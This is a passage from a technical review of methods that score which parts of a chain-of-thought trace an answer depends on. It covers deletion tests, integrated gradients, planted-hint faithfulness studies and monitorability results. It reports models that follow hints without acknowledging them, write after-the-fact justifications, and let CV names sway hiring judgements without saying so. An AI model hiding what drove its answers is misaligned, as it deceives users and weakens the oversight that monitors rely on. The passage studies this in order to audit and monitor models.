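A method can get a good deletion score without finding the right text. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model has to retrieve eight pieces of information from a long passage, so the relevant sentences are known. Information Flow Routes, an earlier method that traces influential computations through a network, had a better deletion score than DeltaTrace on this task (0.371 against 0.429). But its top 10% of tokens included only 1.2% of the relevant ones, compared with 13.6% for DeltaTrace and about 10% expected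 from a random ranking.

The deletion test measures the probability of the whole response, including its reasoning, so masking a word that affects the response's style or format can lower the score as much as masking a fact. When researchers know which text the model needs, checking whether a method finds that text is probably the better test, but nobody knows this in advance for a mathematical trace.

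### Credit for the final step

Methods that disagree about individual segments may still share a bias towards the end of a trace. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) studied school mathematics problems in English, French, German, Bengali and Chinese using ContextCite, which removes different combinations of steps and fits a linear model to the probability of the language model's answer. They preferred ContextCite to integrated gradients because adding up token scores might lose information about whole steps.

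In all five languages, the step just before the answer most often had the highest score. A plain gradient method, tested on only eight problems in each of three languages, showed the same rise towards the end. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and answered just 3.6% of the Bengali questions correctly.

The final step of a school mathematics problem usually contains the last calculation and its result, so it may get credit for the same reason as the restatement in the three-segment example. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps that stated the answer, along with everything after the point where the model could answer. Among the remaining steps, position had little correlation with predicted importance. The models and problems differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the credit for late steps comes from stating the answer. Removing such statements and scoring the trace again with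 integrated gradients could test this.

### What each method changes, and what it costs

Among the methods below, only resampling lets the model write new reasoning after a change. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* says resampling requires hundreds of continuations per prompt, and proposes training small classifiers to predict resampling's results from a model's internal states. In the table, $M$ is the number of segments (or steps, sentences or units) and $N$ is the number of tokens.

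| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential appending | Where the trace ends | Text before that point | $M + 1$ forced answers |
| Leave-one-out | One segment at a time | All other segments | $M + 1$ forward runs |
| Shapley value, 100 sampled orders | Which segments are present | Their wording and order in the text | $100M$ forward runs |
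| Integrated gradients | All trace embeddings together, from padding to real values | Length of the trace and the answer being scored | 50 forward and backward passes |
| Plain gradient | Each embedding, by a tiny amount | Wording of the whole text | One forward and one backward pass |
| Greedy removal | More and more steps | Wording and order of the remaining steps | One backward pass per step, plus checks of each attempted removal |
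| OAR-P | One token at a time | All other tokens | $N + 1$ forward runs |
| OAR-G | All embeddings, by a little noise | Wording of the whole text | Two forward runs and one backward pass |
| AttriCoT | One unit at a time | All other units | $M + 1$ forward runs, which score every later unit |
| Attention masking | Later tokens' access to one sentence | Wording of the whole text | $M + 1$ forward runs |
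| ContextCite | Combinations of steps | Remaining steps and the answer | 32 forward runs in the multilingual study |
| DeltaTrace | All chosen prompt tokens together | The model's response | Two forward runs and one backward pass |
| Resampling | One segment and all text after it | All earlier text | About $100M$ continuations |

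## What can the scores not show about how the model reached its answer?

Even exact scores from an ideal baseline would measure only how much the answer depends on each part of the trace. They would not show whether the trace gives the real reason for the answer, since a model can rely on a derivation that it wrote to fit a conclusion it reached some other way.

### Traces that leave out a hint

Researchers test for this with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, or a fake data field that lists B as the answer. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

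In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the gap. The score also depends on the judge, the language model used to classify whether a trace acknowledges the hint. A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, compared two judges on the same DeepSeek-R1 traces. Claude 3 Opus counted considerably fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8, giving a rate close to the 2025 figure. The exact rates are therefore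 uncertain, but all these studies found many traces that leave out a hint the model followed.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a mathematics problem. When the user suggested B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion.

If we scored that trace with B as the target, the derivation could get a high score, and the score could be accurate. Macar and colleagues showed that text written under a hint can still push the model towards the hinted answer after the hint is removed. They call this "nudged reasoning", and there may be no single false sentence in it. The high-scoring segments would look ordinary and would really influence the answer, but a reader who took them for the whole explanation would miss the hint.

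The same thing can happen without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and changed only the name on each CV. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely. In a regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women's and White men's names on average. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such traces. A segment score could correctly mark the sentence about being overqualified as important, but it wouldn't show that the model writes such sentences more often for some names than for others.

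### Scoring the hint itself

If the integration path includes the question, a hint in the question gets its own score. A high score for a hint that the trace never mentions would be good evidence that the trace omits something that influenced the answer. But part of the hint's influence runs through the trace, and the method counts that part in the trace's score rather than the hint's.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two parts. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes after each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

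$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the original trace. The indirect effect keeps the original question but uses the trace written under the hint. Here are some invented values of $p_h$:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
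| Question with the hint | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The hint raises the probability by 0.75, of which 0.30 is the direct effect, 0.40 is the indirect effect, and 0.05 is an interaction between the two. If we treat the hint and the change of trace as two inputs to the simplest function that fits these values, integrated gradients assign 0.325 to the hint and 0.425 to the trace. The trace gets more than half the credit, although the hint caused the entire change.

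With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for three small models on all three sets of questions. They meant to include only traces that don't mention the hint, but their automated judge caught just 31% of the mentions, so some of the included traces probably mention it. They argue that a trace without the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. This is a fair point about how to describe the trace, but a reader still can't tell from the trace whether the hint mattered.

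### Justifications can depend on their steps more than honest solutions do

Strong dependence on the written steps is not reliable evidence of honest reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues studied a benchmark of traces that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For two open models, the benchmark included a leave-one-out score for each trace, which is the average change in the probability of the model's own answer when one step is missing. Among traces with correct answers, this score averaged 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for after-the-fact justifications.

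They suggest that a model that can solve the problem still reaches the answer when a step is missing, while a model justifying a given conclusion cannot. Redundancy may also contribute, since a careful solution with several checks gets low leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients might show a smaller difference for that reason, but the study didn't test them.

The annotators could judge only the text, not the computation behind it. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test with traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and again the answer depended more on the steps in justifications than on those in honest traces. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because the honest traces came from problems the model had solved without help, where we would expect it to reach its answer even with a step missing.

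### Copying the answer

Once a trace contains the line "the answer is 399", the model can copy the number. We can't tell from a high score for that line whether the model could have worked out 399 from the rest of the trace.

A simple control is to remove the stated answer and score the trace again. In the example of the hall with broken seats, both the derivation and the check end in 399. Without that number, they end in "408 − 9 is" and "minus 9 is". We also measure the answer probability again. If it is still 0.90, the remaining text is enough for the model to reach the answer, and the new scores attribute the answer to parts of that text. If it drops to 0.25, the model was mostly copying, and little is left to attribute. Nikankin and colleagues removed answer-stating steps before searching for important ones, and excluded any trace that was no longer sufficient without them.

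Even with this control, the model may copy 408 and do one easy subtraction. To find out whether it can also compute 408, we would have to remove that number too, then each earlier result, back to the question.

Another option is to change the stated number instead of removing it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add two three-digit numbers and altered the total just before the model had to repeat it. The model repeated the altered total only about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model gave the original total, it had already determined the answer independently of the trace. But the earlier partial sums were still in the trace, so the model could also have added the last two numbers again.

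They also found that altering a number can change how the model uses the text. For one intermediate sum, they altered the model's internal states instead of the text. Changes in the middle layers usually produced the altered result, while changes in the earliest layers usually left the original result unchanged. They suggest that the early layers detect the error and the model then works around it. If so, tests with false numbers understate how much the model relies on a trace that contains no errors.

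### When there is little to divide

When the model can answer without reasoning, the trace adds little to the answer probability. Normalised strengths don't show this, because they sum to 1 however much the trace adds.

Suppose one trace raises the answer probability from 0.95 to 0.97 and another raises it from 0.10 to 0.90. Each trace has three segments of equal length, and all the token scores are positive.

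| Segment | Score in the first trace | Score in the second trace | Normalised strength in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0.004 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Derivation | 0.010 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Check | 0.006 | 0.24 | 30% |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.80 | 100% |

The two traces have identical normalised strengths, although the derivation contributes 40 times as much in the second. Anyone who publishes normalised strengths should therefore also publish the difference $F(x) - F(x')$. Including the answer probability for the question alone would also help, since a trace of padding may not give the same prediction as no trace.

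Nikankin and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping only questions that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when it had to answer immediately.

The total that the scores divide among the parts of a trace depends on the model as well as the question. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave models hints that they had to decode, and compared their decoding accuracy with and without written reasoning. When decoding required multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. For a trace containing the same multiplication, the total could therefore be large for GPT-5.5 and almost zero for Claude Opus 4.8.

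A small difference doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. The model may be able to answer without the trace and still use it when it is there, as GPT-OSS-20B apparently did about half the time.

### Explaining the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues use the correct answer as the target, so their scores measure support for that answer even when the model gives a different one.

Suppose the model in the hall example stops after the wrong attempt and answers 389. The probability of 399 falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while the probability of 389 rises from 0.05 to 0.80. With 399 as the target, the signed scores sum to −0.10. They show which segments reduced support for the correct answer, but not why the model chose 389 rather than another wrong answer, such as 398. If the target is 389 instead, the scores sum to +0.75, and the multiplication mistake should account for much of that total.

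To ask why the model preferred 389 to 399, we can use the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$F = \log P(389) - \log P(399)$$

Integrated gradients is linear, so a segment's score for this target is its score for $\log P(389)$ minus its score for $\log P(399)$. In the example, $F$ rises by about 3.5, of which 2.8 comes from the rise in $\log P(389)$ and 0.7 from the fall in $\log P(399)$.

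For the incorrect traces that Wang and colleagues analysed, strength measures influence on an answer that the model didn't give. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by using the text that the model wrote as the target.

The choice of target also matters in studies of planted hints. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints towards wrong answers on questions that the model gets right without a hint, so if the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint is the likely cause. With the correct answer as the target, the steps that derive the hinted answer would probably get a negative total score. The hinted answer is the right target for explaining the switch.

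Hints towards the correct answer avoid this conflict but are harder to interpret, because the model may have solved the problem by itself. In the LessWrong post, models retried, without any hint, questions they had first got wrong. Given five attempts in total, they got about 41% of these questions right at least once.

### A false step can raise the answer probability

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes "cancel the sixes, which leaves 1/4". Cancelling digits is not a valid method, but it gives the right result here, so the step raises the probability of the answer. It could easily score as highly as the valid step of dividing both numbers by 16. A reader would have to check the mathematics to find the mistake.

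A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the steps before it are sound either. Kang and colleagues put false sums into traces, let the model continue, and classified 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In 13%, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that it had abandoned its written steps. In 10%, it added a step that made the false number look like part of a roundabout solution.

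### Where dependence is enough

Knowing what the answer depends on is still useful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a trace can contain enough information for monitoring even if it leaves out some influences. It treats the trace more as a scratchpad that a model needs for difficult work than as a report of everything the model did.

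To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and METR found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the main steps of working it out. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, which could have made them more likely to show that they had used them.

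Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their eleven newer models. The rate at which GPT-5.5 followed hints without disclosing them was 38 percentage points above the baseline for simple hints, but only 5 points above it for hints that needed computation. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to use the harder hints silently or just less inclined to follow them.

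These results make the undivided difference more informative. If a model has almost no chance of giving the answer without the trace and a high chance with it, the trace probably contains some of the necessary work, unless it simply states the answer. That work may still support a conclusion that came from a hint.

The scores are enough for some uses. Someone choosing training text wants passages that help a model reach correct answers, whatever first caused them. Someone with time to check only three steps of a long solution should check the three that the answer depends on most, because a mistake there is more likely to matter. Someone shortening a trace can use the scores to decide what to try removing, then run the model to see whether it still answers correctly.

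Knowing how much an answer depends on each sentence of a trace is not enough for an audit. For example, an employer can't tell from the scores whether a model treats candidates differently because of their names. The direct test is to change the name on the CV and run the model again.
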